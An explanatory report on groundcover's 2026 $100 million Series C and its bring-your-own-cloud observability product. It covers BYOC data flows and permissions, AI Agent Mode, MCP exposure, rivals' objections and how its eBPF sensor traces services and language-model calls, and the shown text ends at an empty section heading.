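# groundcover's $100 million Series C and bring-your-own-cloud observability

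## What did groundcover announce, and what does its product do?

groundcover, which writes its name in lower case, is an Israeli-American company that sells observability software. Observability is the practice of working out what running software is doing, and why it fails, from the data it emits. Engineers rely on it when a website slows down or an app loses orders and nobody knows which of its many parts is at fault. It is an old market with large incumbents, Datadog above all, and groundcover differs from most of them in three ways. It keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, an arrangement the industry calls bring-your-own-cloud (BYOC). It collects much of that data through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. And it charges by the machine, where many rivals charge by the amount of data.

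### The funding round

On 29 July 2026, groundcover announced that it had raised $100 million in a Series C, usually a start-up's third large round of outside investment after its seed money. One Peak, a London firm that invests in growing technology companies, led the round. The press release from groundcover (2026) lists one other new investor, Morgan Stanley Expansion Capital, and four existing investors: Zeev Ventures, Angular Ventures, Heavybit and Jibe. Heavybit co-led the seed round and has a board seat. Proskauer (2026), the law firm that advised One Peak, published the same list of investors in August.

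The Series C brought groundcover's total funding to $160 million, up from $60 million in April 2025, when CTech's *Groundcover raises $35M Series B to dethrone Datadog* covered the previous round. The release gives no valuation, but Globes' *Full stack observability co groundcover raises $100m* (2026) put it at about $500 million, citing unnamed market sources.

According to groundcover, a "major part" of the money will pay for sales and marketing in North America. The company also wants to enter new regions, sell jointly with the big cloud providers, and expand its product, particularly its AI features. It did not publish a dollar breakdown. Chief executive Shahar Azulay told CTech in *We want to replace Datadog* that groundcover would also hire more engineers and might buy "talented teams".

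Some of this has already happened. A late-August company release, *groundcover's Partner-Sourced Pipeline Grows Eightfold as Company Expands Global Reseller Network* (2026), reports that partners bring in more than 10% of the sales pipeline and that Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses account for half of that, up from nothing. These are prospective deals, so the figures are not yet a good measure of revenue. In September, groundcover made its first acquisition (Riley, 2026, *Groundcover picks up Kubernetes optimization startup Wand in its first acquisition*).

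### The founders and the incident behind the company

Azulay and Yechezkel Rabinovich, the chief technology officer, founded groundcover in 2021. They had served together in the cyber unit of the Israeli Prime Minister's Office. Azulay managed machine learning at Apple and, according to his groundcover biography, *Shahar Azulay*, held senior posts at DayTwo and Cymotive Technologies. Rabinovich spent eight years in the unit and was later chief architect at CyberMDX, a healthcare security company. The company has 140 employees, 80 in Israel and the rest in Boston and San Francisco.

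Rabinovich described the company's origin on a podcast, Software Engineering Radio's *Yechezkel Rabinovich on Kubernetes Observability* (2023). Customers of a system he worked on were losing data somewhere in a pipeline of about 30 microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. The team was already paying for a great many logs, but nobody could read through 20 or 30 million lines. So the engineers added about a million counters to the code to measure how much data entered and left each stage. After around two months, they had found the leak but still had to fix it.

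### One slow order, seen three ways

Telemetry is the general word for the data that observability works on, and most of it comes as logs, metrics and traces. A single example shows how they differ. OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of tools for producing and moving telemetry, maintains a model online shop for demonstrations. In the diagram in OpenTelemetry's *Demo Architecture*, the shop's frontend calls a checkout service, checkout calls shipping, and shipping calls a service named quote, which works out the delivery price. Suppose a shopper presses "place order" and waits four seconds for a page that normally takes less than half a second. (The timings are made up; the chain of services is the demo's own.)

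A log is a timestamped message that a program writes as it runs. The demo's checkout service writes one when an order goes through, recording the order's ID, shipping cost and total price. The slow order did succeed, so its log looks normal, and an engineer who searches the logs for errors finds none.

A metric is a number the system tracks over time, such as requests per minute or the average time a request takes. Metrics are more helpful here, because a chart of checkout times shows a jump at, say, 14:05 and gives some idea of how many shoppers it affects. But each of the four services waits for the one behind it, so all four charts jump together, and an engineer who doesn't know the order of the calls can't tell which service is slowing down the others.

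A trace follows one request through the whole chain. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes it as a set of spans, each of which records one operation with its timing. For the slow order the spans might look like this:

| Service | Length of span | Spent waiting for the next service | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| frontend | 4.0 s | 3.9 s | 0.1 s |
| checkout | 3.9 s | 3.7 s | 0.2 s |
| shipping | 3.7 s | 3.6 s | 0.1 s |
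| quote | 3.6 s | none | 3.6 s |

The delay is in quote, but the trace doesn't show why. To find out, the engineer can go back to the logs and, out of millions of lines, read only the few that quote wrote during those 3.6 seconds. One of them may well be a warning about a connection that timed out.

On the podcast, Rabinovich used "trace" more loosely, to mean the record of a single call between two services, which is a span in OpenTelemetry's terminology. The slow order involves three such calls. Three separate records with timings are useful, but someone still has to establish that they belong to the same order.

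### Where the data comes from, and why people throw it away

Spans record when each call began and ended. Developers have traditionally produced them through instrumentation, which means adding code or libraries that make a program emit telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Checkout Service* provides an example. The developers start a tracing library when the program starts, then wrap the part of the program that receives requests and each part that sends them. They add by hand facts that a general-purpose library couldn't know to record, such as the order ID and the number of items. They also install a component that sends the trace's identifier with every outgoing call, so that the next service can add its own span to the same trace.

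All of that covers one service. The four services in the chain are written in four languages (TypeScript, Go, Rust and PHP), and each language needs its own library. groundcover's main technical selling point is that customers can skip most of this work. One copy of its collector, which the company calls a sensor, runs on each machine and watches programs from the kernel, with no change to their code. Customers who want more detail can also add OpenTelemetry, as SiliconANGLE's *Cloud observability startup Groundcover raises $100M in funding* (2026) notes, but they then have to change their code.

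Storing telemetry costs money. A shop that takes a thousand orders a second produces more than 86 million traces a day, nearly all of them for orders that went fine. Companies usually cut the cost by sampling, which means storing only some of the telemetry, chosen at random or by rule. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* recommends considering this at about a thousand traces a second or more, and notes that in busy systems 1% of the traces can often represent the other 99% very accurately.

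A 1% sample of the shop's traffic keeps 864,000 traces a day. If one order in twenty is slow, about 43,000 of those traces will be slow ones, far more than anyone needs to identify quote as the cause. But a 1% sample will probably miss a rare fault. If a customer calls to complain that all five of their orders went wrong, the chance that the sample includes even one of the five is about 5%.

Head sampling decides at random whether to keep a request's trace when the request starts, before anyone can know whether it will be slow. Tail sampling waits until the request has finished, so it can keep every slow or failed one. The sampler must hold all the spans in the meantime, which OpenTelemetry says can require dozens or even hundreds of machines. groundcover advertises "unsampled" telemetry, meaning that it drops nothing, but in OpenTelemetry's documentation a trace that is "not sampled" is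 one that the system has dropped.

Metrics also become more expensive as their cardinality grows. Cardinality is the number of distinct combinations of labels that a metric has. Suppose the shop labels its checkout times by five regions, four payment methods and three app versions. That makes up to 60 combinations, and the database stores a separate series of numbers for each. Adding a customer label with 100,000 possible values raises the maximum to six million. For this reason, the documentation of Prometheus, an open-source system for storing metrics, warns developers never to use user IDs or email addresses as labels. Grafana Labs' *Use bounded labels* also warns that every new value creates another billable series. Engineers who follow this advice save a lot of money, but they can no longer use their metrics to find out which customers are having problems.

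### Machines, and what groundcover does with them

A real shop would run several copies of each service across a group of machines, called a cluster. Many companies use software called Kubernetes to manage this. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* calls the worker machines nodes. If a node fails, Kubernetes restarts the lost programs on another one. This helps shoppers, but the copy of the quote service that handled the slow order may no longer exist by the time an engineer investigates. The engineer then has only the telemetry that the system stored while that copy was running.

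The machine itself can also be the cause. Quote may be slow because another program on the same node has used up the memory, and reading quote's code would not reveal that. Each node has its own kernel, so a sensor in the kernel can observe both the machine and the programs on it. Rabinovich considers this one of the main attractions of eBPF.

In groundcover's billing, a host is one monitored machine, either a Kubernetes node or another Linux machine. For Kubernetes, the charge depends on the average number of nodes that the sensor monitors over a month, whatever their size, according to groundcover's *Predictable price*. A customer with 20 nodes pays groundcover the same fee whether it produces a gigabyte or a terabyte of telemetry a day. The customer also pays its cloud provider for storage, since the data sits in its own account. SiliconANGLE reports that customers can limit that bill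 by keeping new logs on fast flash drives and moving old ones to cheaper, slower storage.

Groundcover offers tools for searching the stored data and, more recently, Agent Mode. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to carry out a task. According to Kerner (2026), in *Groundcover raises $100M as observability pivots from monitoring to AI infrastructure*, Agent Mode lets engineers investigate a problem in logs and traces without writing queries by hand. Azulay says it helps them fix problems too. Groundcover's product also monitors the AI agents that customers run themselves.

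### The argument for raising the money

groundcover justifies the round by arguing that AI increases the volume of telemetry, that vendors who charge by volume push customers to discard some of it, and that AI agents act badly on the incomplete data that remains. *The grid software runs on* (Azulay, 2026) makes this argument at length, using the electricity grid as a running comparison. groundcover has a commercial interest in the argument, so the sections below test each step.

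Azulay writes that the telemetry needed to monitor modern systems is "doubling every few months". That could mean four times as much data after a year, if it doubles every six months, or 16 times as much, if it doubles every three. Neither the post nor the press release cites a measurement. It is easier to believe that the volume is growing than that it is growing this fast, because a company that adds an AI agent to its shop has to record the agent's model calls and tool calls as well as everything it recorded before. If other agents investigate the failures, they will also use the data, and they can read through more raw logs than people would.

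The complaint about pricing is older than the AI boom. "Your vendor makes money when you send more", Azulay writes, so customers learn to send less. SiliconANGLE reports that a start-up may leave a development environment unmonitored to save money. Azulay gives the example of b.well, a healthcare technology company that, under its previous tool, sampled only a quarter of its production data and dropped all its logs. The Next Web's *groundcover raises $100M to build observability for the AI era* notes that groundcover's pitch has hardly changed over several rounds, and Azulay told CTech that the problem "existed before AI". If so, the case for cheaper telemetry storage doesn't depend on AI agents, although the company's larger ambitions do.

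The claim about agents is the newest of the three and has the least evidence. Azulay writes that an agent with a partial picture "acts on the gaps with total confidence", where a tired human might have sensed that something was off. The post offers no experiment to support this. In the shop, the worry could be justified or misplaced, depending on which data was missing. If the owners had left quote unmonitored to save money, the trace would end at shipping, with 3.7 unexplained seconds. An engineer who knows the shop would remember that shipping calls quote, but an agent might blame shipping and restart it, to no effect. If the owners had instead monitored all four services and kept a random 1% of the traces, the agent would have thousands of complete examples that point to quote, though it would probably have no record of the one customer with five failed orders.

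## How does bring-your-own-cloud work, and what leaves the customer's account?

Most observability companies sell software as a service (SaaS), which they host themselves. Customers send their logs, metrics and traces to the vendor's cloud account and pay a single bill that includes the vendor's own cloud costs. With self-hosting, customers install the software in their own cloud account, and their engineers handle upgrades, backups and outages. Bring-your-own-cloud (BYOC) is a middle option in which the software runs in the customer's account but the vendor keeps it running.

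| | Whose cloud account | Who operates the software | Who pays the cloud bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted (SaaS) | Vendor's | Vendor | Vendor, which recovers the cost in its price |
| Self-hosted | Customer's | Customer | Customer |
| BYOC | Customer's | Vendor | Customer, on top of the vendor's fee |

The machines usually belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but the holder of the account that rents them decides who has access.

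A bring-your-own-cloud (BYOC) system has a data plane, which processes and stores the customer's data, and a control plane, which configures and manages the data plane. The data plane runs in the customer's cloud account, and the vendor runs the control plane from its own account.

Vanlightly, in *On the future of cloud services and BYOC*, traces bring-your-own-cloud to the managed service providers of the 1990s and calls the data company Databricks the pioneer of the modern form. groundcover launched its version, inCloud, in February 2024, according to APMdigest's *groundcover Launches inCloud* (2024).

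Vendors now use the term "BYOC" loosely. *Best BYOC Observability Tools in 2026*, a guide by groundcover's rival Metoro, warns that some "BYOC" products still send raw logs and traces to a region the vendor controls. *True BYOC* (Dotis, 2026), on groundcover's blog, describes a variant called "bring your own bucket", in which the raw data sits in the customer's storage but the search engine runs in the vendor's cloud, so every search pulls data out of the customer's account. The vendor also pays for the computing, so it usually still charges by volume.

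### The path of one trace

In the slow order described earlier, the quote service needs 3.6 seconds to work out a delivery price. The sensor on quote's machine detects the request arriving from shipping and the answer leaving, and records the call. The next section explains how it does this from the kernel. According to groundcover's *Overview*, the sensor begins processing the data on the node, before anything reaches a disk.

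The sensor sends its record to what groundcover calls the backend, which stores and searches telemetry. In the standard setup, the backend runs in its own Kubernetes cluster, separate from the clusters it monitors. It also receives data from Prometheus, OpenTelemetry and the cloud provider's own services. The record of the call to quote goes into ClickHouse, a database that holds the logs, traces and Kubernetes events. A component called the metrics ingester combines the metrics from all the sensors, limits their cardinality, and passes them to a separate database, VictoriaMetrics.

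Older records can move from ClickHouse to object storage, the cheap bulk storage that every large cloud provider sells. Amazon's version is called S3.

The next morning, an engineer opens groundcover in a browser and searches for slow calls to quote. Groundcover's cloud serves the web interface and handles the login, while the search runs on databases in the customer's account. The results return through groundcover's cloud, whose functions, according to groundcover, include "routing the data from the groundcover backend to the user's browser". The rows that the engineer asked to see therefore leave the customer's account, while the stored telemetry remains there.

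In the standard setup, the record left the shop's cluster as soon as the sensor sent it to the backend's cluster, so the same page's claim that "no data ever needs to leave your cluster" is wrong for that setup. This matters little if the shop owns both clusters, but the telemetry still has to cross a network. In an older groundcover guide, *Setup Managed inCloud with AWS*, it crossed the public internet by default, with a private connection as an option.

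### What groundcover can do inside the account

On Amazon's cloud, AWS, groundcover prefers customers to create a new account for the backend alone. Each AWS account has its own users, permissions and resource quotas, so a mistake in one doesn't easily spread to another. Customers can use an existing account instead. In that case, according to groundcover's *Setup BYOC with AWS*, the company limits itself to resources with certain tags and to certain parts of the network.

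The customer next gives groundcover a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that an outsider can take on. In groundcover's older guide, the customer creates the role by hand, names groundcover's control plane as the party that may use it, and adds an identifier supplied by groundcover. Most of groundcover's permissions to change resources depend on tags. It may alter resources tagged as owned by groundcover, but may only view those tagged "read". However, one clause of the policy allows every S3 action, including reading and deleting files, on a list of storage resources. If that list includes the buckets that hold archived telemetry, groundcover can read them with this role alone. The current installer checks the permissions automatically and takes 20 to 30 minutes, compared with about two hours for the old process.

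groundcover's *BYOC* describes three network restrictions:

- Routing rules stop groundcover from sending traffic to the customer's production workloads.
- Routing rules also keep public traffic away from the backend.
- The interface through which administrators control the backend's cluster is open to two internet addresses, both of them groundcover's.

These rules protect the shop's production systems better than its telemetry. An intruder who took over groundcover's control plane would have trouble reaching the checkout service. The telemetry would be easier to reach, because the control plane installs and updates the databases that store it, and anyone who can replace a database's software can generally read its data.

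groundcover's sales material obscures this. groundcover's *Bring Your Own Cloud (BYOC) Observability* promises that the company "never has direct access to your environment". Dotis is more candid and writes that a BYOC vendor "does operate inside a piece of your cloud", but adds that its access stops short of the data plane. That is hard to reconcile with the documentation, in which the control plane manages the storage, the clusters and the workloads in the account. The data plane is made of those things.

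The company's argument about staff access is stronger. Hicks (2026) writes on groundcover's blog, in *BYOC Architecture Tradeoffs and Real World Lessons*, that employees can't impersonate a customer's users by default and need an explicit invitation to get in. This would stop a curious support engineer from browsing the shop's logs, but it doesn't remove the control plane's standing permissions.

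### Does the data stay in the customer's cloud?

In April, Dotis (2026) wrote in *BYOC*, "Your data never leaves your cloud." This agrees with the documentation on where data is stored. According to groundcover's *FAQ*, the company's own cloud stores account information, user access, and general facts about each cluster, such as its name and number of nodes. The list does not include logs, traces or metrics.

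The claim is false as a description of where data travels, because search results pass through groundcover's cloud on their way to the browser. groundcover says that the information is encrypted "all the way to the in-cluster data sources" and that only the customer's own authenticated users can see it. This could mean that the encryption runs unbroken from the browser to the backend, so groundcover can't read the data it carries. It could also mean that two encrypted connections meet in groundcover's cloud, as is common on the web, and that the data is briefly readable there. A hospital whose rules forbid outsiders to store patient data can accept either arrangement, but one whose contracts forbid sending such data through a third party at all would need to ask groundcover which arrangement it uses or choose another version of the product.

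groundcover also collects logs and performance figures from its own components in the customer's account. It says that this data is anonymous and contains nothing about the customer's environment, and customers can opt out. Database logs often include the text of queries, and a query can contain a customer's name or an order number, so a shop with sensitive data has some reason to do so.

Two other versions keep more inside. They differ from BYOC in who does the work as well as in where the data goes:

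| | Who runs the backend | Where the web interface runs | Where users log in |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOC | groundcover | groundcover's cloud | groundcover's cloud |
| On-premises | Customer | Customer's environment | An outside login service |
| Air-gapped | Customer | Customer's environment | Customer's environment |

With the on-premises version, search results no longer pass through groundcover. The sample configuration in groundcover's *On-premise deployment* also turns off the reports about groundcover's components. This version needs an outside connection only for login, which uses Auth0, and the air-gapped version needs no outside connection at all. With either version, the customer loses the main convenience of BYOC because its own engineers have to maintain the databases. The on-premises version is available only on groundcover's Enterprise plan.

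### Where the AI models run

groundcover's Agent Mode sends telemetry to a language model, and many observability vendors run such models on their own infrastructure. Dotis argues that this defeats the purpose of BYOC. The customer has kept its data at home for legal reasons and then has to send it out whenever the AI is to be of any use.

groundcover avoids most of this problem. Suppose an engineer asks Agent Mode why checkout was slow. According to groundcover's *Privacy & Security*, the question goes to a service inside the customer's deployment, together with the page and time range on the engineer's screen. The service searches the telemetry with that engineer's permissions, passes the relevant results to the model, and returns the answer to the browser. It stores the conversation in the customer's deployment and deletes it after 30 days without activity. Agent Mode also does much of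 its processing in the database, according to groundcover's *The AI that investigates your stack, from inside it*, so the model sees fewer raw records.

The models are Anthropic's Claude models, which customers rent from their own cloud provider under BYOC. On AWS they do this through a service called Bedrock, and Google and Microsoft have equivalents. Cloud Native Now's *groundcover Launches BYOC AI Mode to Keep Observability Data in Customer Clouds* reports that customers pay Amazon directly for using the model.

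Requests to the models go through the customer's account, but the models run on Bedrock, a service that Amazon operates, rather than on the customer's machines. groundcover itself tells on-premises customers that they need a network connection to reach Bedrock. Azulay overstates this in an interview, TFiR's *groundcover ai observability data sovereignty*, by describing the models as "running in their VPC", the customer's private network within the cloud. Most BYOC customers won't mind Amazon running the models, since they already trust it with the database.

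Customers may also mind where their data is processed. In May 2026, groundcover's privacy page promised that data "stays in-region". groundcover now promises there only that data stays in the customer's cloud account, and warns that AWS may route requests to another region. On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, the location depends on the settings. groundcover's *From BYOC to full on-premise* still offers storage and processing in the region of the customer's choice. A German company that has to keep its data in Germany should therefore check how its model service is set up before it switches on Agent Mode.

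Administrators can also connect Agent Mode directly to Anthropic or OpenAI with their own key. Telemetry then leaves the cloud account, but by the customer's choice. Air-gapped customers can use Agent Mode only if they can reach a model without the internet.

The privacy page in groundcover's documentation lists "groundcover Cloud (default)" as the first deployment option, separate from BYOC on AWS. Yet Azulay (2026), in *BYOC for Everyone*, calls BYOC "our only deployment model", and groundcover's *Why BYOC is the future* states that there is no shared SaaS version. The entry may be outdated or a mistake. If it is accurate, a promise that data stays "in your cloud account" means little to a customer whose backend is in groundcover's account.

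### What outside AI agents take with them

Engineers can also connect third-party AI agents, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents reach outside tools and data. groundcover says its MCP server brings logs, traces, metrics, events and details of Kubernetes resources "directly into your agent's context".

More data can leave the customer's account by this route than by any other. Under BYOC, the agent connects to an address on groundcover's own domain, so the telemetry passes through there first. It then goes wherever the agent's model runs, which for most commercial agents is a data centre that the shop doesn't control. If the agent finds the log line where the quote service reported a connection timeout, and that line includes a shopper's address, the AI company receives the address too. How long the company keeps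 it depends on the company's own terms.

On-premises and air-gapped customers use their own MCP address, so their data bypasses groundcover but still goes to the AI company. The exposure can also grow quickly, because an administrator can set up the connection once for everyone in the company who uses Cursor, though each user still has to log in. By default, the connection then serves the agents that run in Cursor's cloud.

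Dotis warned in August that when a vendor's AI runs outside the customer's cloud, the customer's questions and prompts leave that cloud along with the telemetry. The same is true of an outside agent connected through MCP, although the customer chose that agent and can disconnect it.

### Objections from engineers and rivals

Jack Vanlightly, an engineer at the data-streaming company Confluent, published the fullest case against BYOC in 2023. Confluent sold a vendor-hosted service and was losing some deals to BYOC competitors, so he had a commercial interest, but most of his points are about engineering.

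Vanlightly argues that security depends on who can install code and read data, regardless of whose name is on the account. A vendor with no access would have to repair the system by video call, so vendors soon add some form of emergency access. He recommends encryption instead. Many SaaS companies let customers hold the keys to their stored data and withdraw them at any time. Customers can also encrypt data before sending it, so that the vendor can never read it. This second method suits observability badly because the vendor's software has to search the customer's logs for errors, which it can't easily do if it can't read them.

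Other BYOC vendors have tried to narrow the access. Metoro's *Bring your own cloud* describes a design in which a small program in the customer's cluster checks for new settings every five minutes, and Metoro's control plane never opens a connection into the cluster. Metoro's engineers need the customer's approval for emergency access. groundcover's clusters accept connections from its control plane, so Metoro's design is stricter on this point. But a customer of either company still runs whatever software the vendor sends. Redpanda, another data-streaming company, gives security reviewers a single page on what its software may do in a customer's account, what information it sends back and how emergency access works. groundcover spreads such details over half a dozen pages that aren't always consistent.

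Briefly's *Grafana CTO Tom Wilkie talks limits of Bring Your Own Cloud* reports that Grafana Labs treats a customer's account as another, isolated region of its own cloud. Dotis quotes Wilkie as saying that the product "isn't designed to solve privacy concerns", and cites this as proof that groundcover is different. groundcover does have stronger separation on paper, but both companies operate software inside the customer's account, and groundcover's customers would do well to heed Wilkie's caution too.

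Vanlightly's second complaint is that BYOC wastes capacity. A system has to be large enough for its busiest moment. If all of a shop's orders arrive in one minute out of every five, it needs five times the capacity of a shop that gets the same number of orders evenly. A SaaS vendor can share machines among thousands of customers because their busy moments fall at different times, but a BYOC customer has to pay for enough machines to handle its own peak. groundcover says that its backend grows and shrinks automatically, which helps, but Vanlightly points out that databases are slow to resize because data has to move between machines.

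This affects small customers most, because the backend's databases have to run even if the customer produces hardly any telemetry. Hicks concedes that SaaS can spread such base costs more efficiently. Customers on groundcover's free tier pay groundcover nothing, but their cloud provider still charges them for the backend. A BYOC customer may also have to connect two private networks, which takes either careful configuration or a paid service. Neville-O'Neill (2026), writing on behalf of Bronto, another rival, complains in *BYOC is a trade, not a discount* that enthusiasts for BYOC often leave out such trade-offs.

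Large customers often have discounts from their cloud provider that a young vendor couldn't match, so hosting the software in their own account can cost less than having the vendor host it. Grafana Labs (2025) aims its BYOC product at "mega-scale" customers for this reason.

One of Vanlightly's criticisms is that BYOC vendors usually charge for each machine their software runs on, so they profit when a customer's installation grows. This doesn't apply to groundcover, which charges for the machines it monitors and so earns nothing extra from an inefficient backend. Azulay emphasises this point. But groundcover doesn't pay to run the backend either, so it doesn't save money by making its database more efficient, as a SaaS vendor would. Its incentive to economise comes from customers who add groundcover's bill to their cloud bill before they buy.

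The maintenance objection is the hardest to judge. A successful BYOC vendor must maintain hundreds or thousands of separate installations in accounts it only partly controls. Vanlightly softened his position in 2024 in *BYOC, not "the future of cloud services" but a pillar*, granting that some companies have promised their own customers that data won't leave their networks. Confluent had just agreed to buy a BYOC company, Warpstream. But the only programs Warpstream leaves in the customer's account are simple ones that hold no data. It puts the data in object storage and keeps the most complicated part in its own cloud. In his view, databases that spread their data over their own servers are about the worst thing to run in hundreds of customers' accounts. One of his examples is ClickHouse, which groundcover uses.

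Azulay replies that groundcover spent years building automation for this. He says it now runs "hundreds of isolated single-tenant deployments" that update, resize and recover automatically. Hicks adds that a failure usually affects only one customer, whereas a fault in a shared service can leave every customer without monitoring at once. Both replies are reasonable, and hundreds of paid or trial installations suggest that the model can work at groundcover's present size. But Azulay gives no figures for downtime or failed updates, and a faulty update from the control plane could presumably reach many customers at once. A separate account also wouldn't help the shop if its production systems and monitoring were in the same cloud region and that region went down.

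### When vendor-hosted software is the better choice

groundcover's own blog has advice on this. Hicks wrote it up in March 2026 after a panel with engineers from groundcover and two database companies, ClickHouse and Zilliz, both of which offer BYOC alongside SaaS. A company with no strict rules about where its data must be, he concludes, should choose SaaS by default. BYOC is for companies that do have such rules, or that handle very large amounts of data.

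Two weeks later, Azulay announced "BYOC for Everyone" and argued that a four-person start-up has the same reasons to care about its data as a company of a thousand. The start-up may well care as much, but it is less likely to have a regulator or large client that insists on data residency, and it would pay for a backend that sits idle most of the day. Hicks's advice seems sounder for a company that small, but if Azulay is right that BYOC is groundcover's only model, following that advice means buying from another vendor.

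## How does the sensor observe software and AI calls without code changes?

When the shipping service requests a delivery price from the quote service, each program uses system calls to have its machine's kernel send or receive the data. Code that monitors those calls can observe the traffic of every program on the machine, whatever language the program is written in. eBPF lets a monitoring company run such code in the kernel without changing the shop's code.

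### From a system call to a trace

groundcover calls its sensor Flora. When it starts on a machine, four things happen:

1. The sensor hands the kernel a set of small programs. This takes administrator-level rights.
2. A part of the kernel called the verifier checks each program before it can run, and rejects any that might loop forever or read memory outside its bounds. The kernel then translates the accepted programs into the processor's own instructions.
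3. Each program attaches to a hook, a point at which the kernel will run it. A kprobe is a hook on a function inside the kernel, a tracepoint is a marker that the kernel's developers placed there on purpose, and a uprobe is a hook on a function in an ordinary program or library.
4. Whenever any program on the machine reaches a hook, the attached eBPF program runs. It notes the time, the process and the data, and puts them in memory that it shares with the rest of the sensor, which runs as an ordinary process.

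The ordinary process then has to sort fragments from many connections at once. According to groundcover's *Application Performance Monitoring (APM)*, the process identifies the protocol, reconstructs each connection and matches requests with responses. It adds details from Kubernetes, such as which copies of shipping and quote took part and on which nodes, then turns the result into traces and metrics. For the slow order, one record shows that shipping requested a price from quote and waited 3.6 seconds, and includes the text of the request and response.

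The sensor can only do this for protocols it supports. groundcover's *Supported Technologies* lists twelve, including HTTP, the databases PostgreSQL, MySQL and MongoDB, and the messaging system Kafka. The list covers most of what a typical web company runs, but it omits some technologies, such as Microsoft's SQL Server.

### Reading encrypted traffic

Most traffic between companies is encrypted, and so is much of the traffic within them. Encrypted data is already unreadable by the time it reaches the kernel's network functions, so hooks on those functions are not enough to read it.

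The sensor uses uprobes to read encrypted messages. To send one, a program usually passes the plain text to a library such as OpenSSL by calling a function named SSL_write. A uprobe on that function can copy the text before the library encrypts it. groundcover compares this to a breakpoint in a debugger. To receive a message, the program calls SSL_read, and the probe copies the text after the library decrypts it. The sensor doesn't need the encryption keys, and messages are as secure over the network as before.

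The sensor needs specific support for each encryption library. groundcover supports OpenSSL, Go's built-in encryption and Node.js, but its list doesn't include rustls, which many Rust programs use. The sensor also uses a program's table of function names to find where to place its hook, so it can't read the encrypted traffic of "stripped" programs, from which developers have removed that table.

Java is a bigger exception, since so much business software runs on it. Its encryption code is written in Java and runs on a virtual machine, where uprobes have trouble finding it. groundcover therefore inserts a small Java program into each running Java process. *Enabling SSL Tracing in Java Applications* describes this as "a more traditional approach", which is accurate because groundcover's code now runs inside the application, although the customer's developers still write no code. The page says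 this has more potential to interfere with the application and recommends trying it outside production first. The feature is off by default, so new customers see none of the encrypted traffic from their Java services until someone turns it on.

### A call to a language model

To a sensor, a call to an AI model is an encrypted web request like any other. Suppose the shop adds a support assistant, written in Python, that uses one of Anthropic's Claude models. A customer types, "Where is my order?" The assistant sends the question to Anthropic, together with its standing instructions and a list of tools that the model may ask for. The model replies that it wants the order-lookup tool. The assistant queries the shop's PostgreSQL database, sends the result back to the model, and gets an answer for the customer. The sensor would record something like this (the timings are made up):

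| Record | What it contains | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First call to Anthropic | Instructions, question and list of tools; the model's request to look up the order | 1.4 s |
| Database query | The query and the row it returned | 0.02 s |
| Second call to Anthropic | Everything from the first call, plus the database row; the final answer | 1.9 s |

For each call to an AI model, the sensor extracts the model's name, the delay, any error, the number of tokens, and why the model stopped writing, such as reaching its length limit. groundcover's *LLM Observability* lists all the fields. Tokens are the pieces of text by which AI companies charge, and groundcover calculates the cost from a price table, which customers can replace with their own rates.

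Suppose the assistant gives the wrong delivery date. An engineer can see from the records whether the database had the wrong date, the assistant failed to pass the date to the model, or the model received the right date and still got it wrong. But the records can't show why the model got it wrong, because the model runs on Anthropic's machines, where the shop has no sensor. Some models return a written account of their reasoning, which the sensor would capture with the rest of the response, but that account doesn't always reliably show how the model reached its answer.

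The sensor can also miss what a tool does. It recorded the database lookup because the query went over the network. If the model had instead requested a refund calculation, and the assistant had done the arithmetic in its own code, the sensor would have captured the tool request and, in the next prompt, the result, but not the calculation itself.

groundcover promised more when it launched this feature in August 2025. In its press release, groundcover offered to "identify why outputs fail" and show how agents choose their tools, and advertised visibility into every tool call and session "without modifying application code". The current documentation is more modest. "eBPF gives you the calls," according to groundcover's *AI Observability*, and customers who want to know which agent made which call, or how a tool's result shaped the next prompt, should add OpenTelemetry.

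The sensor automatically detects calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock. Calls to Google's Gemini, or to a model the company runs itself, appear as ordinary web requests without the AI-specific fields. OpenTelemetry's free eBPF tool detects a longer list, including Gemini and Ollama, a program for running models on your own machines.

### Which records belong to the same order?

The slow order leaves three records, which an engineer can join only if each service passes on the trace's identifier. OpenTelemetry puts this identifier in a header called traceparent. A sensor outside the checkout service would have trouble passing it on, because the service handles many orders at once and only its own code can match each outgoing call to its order with certainty.

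groundcover's sensor can read the header if it is there, but doesn't add it. Without it, an engineer has to match the records by their timing and contents. At a thousand orders a second, with one in twenty slow, about 180 slow calls to quote are in progress at any moment (50 new ones each second, lasting 3.6 seconds each). A request for a delivery price may well not include the order's ID.

groundcover's *Traces* accordingly presents the ability to follow a request across services as a benefit of importing traces from other tools, such as OpenTelemetry. This undercuts groundcover's *Introduction*, which talks of "making instrumentation a thing of the past". The claim holds for a narrower job. The sensor's records show that quote takes 3.6 seconds to answer, and groundcover draws a map of which service calls which, so an engineer could trace the delay to quote with no instrumentation at all.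 The customer whose five orders all failed is a harder case. The engineer could search the recorded requests for the customer's ID, but would find only the services that received it.

groundcover's *eBPF vs traditional APM agents* sensibly recommends the sensor for every service, and OpenTelemetry as well for the few that need custom data or complete traces. The guide goes too far only in saying that eBPF can't pass on trace identifiers, since it also describes a tool that does, Beyla. Grafana Labs built Beyla and donated it to OpenTelemetry, which now publishes it as OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI). Beyla can add the identifier to the headers of unencrypted web requests as they leave the machine. For encrypted traffic, it puts the identifier in a lower layer of the network packet, where only another copy of the tool can read it. OpenTelemetry lists this among the features of OBI's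 first stable release, 1.0.0, but still recommends code-level instrumentation for business events and other facts that never leave the program.

Adding OpenTelemetry to an AI application can take just a few lines of Python that run at start-up. The setup guide in groundcover's *AI Observability* suggests doing this with the Traceloop package, which records calls to OpenAI and Anthropic and the steps of several popular agent frameworks. If the sensor also records a call, the call can appear twice, but groundcover counts its cost once.

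The data that such packages produce is not fully uniform. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions, agreed names for the facts in a record, so that one company's software can read another's data. Its conventions for AI calls have had three major revisions in under two years, according to groundcover. A prompt used to go under "gen_ai.prompt" and now goes under "gen_ai.input.messages", but most production software still uses the old name. groundcover translates all three versions into the newest, though its engineers say that data from some agent frameworks still comes out as raw code. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development", so more changes are likely.

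### Watching what an agent does

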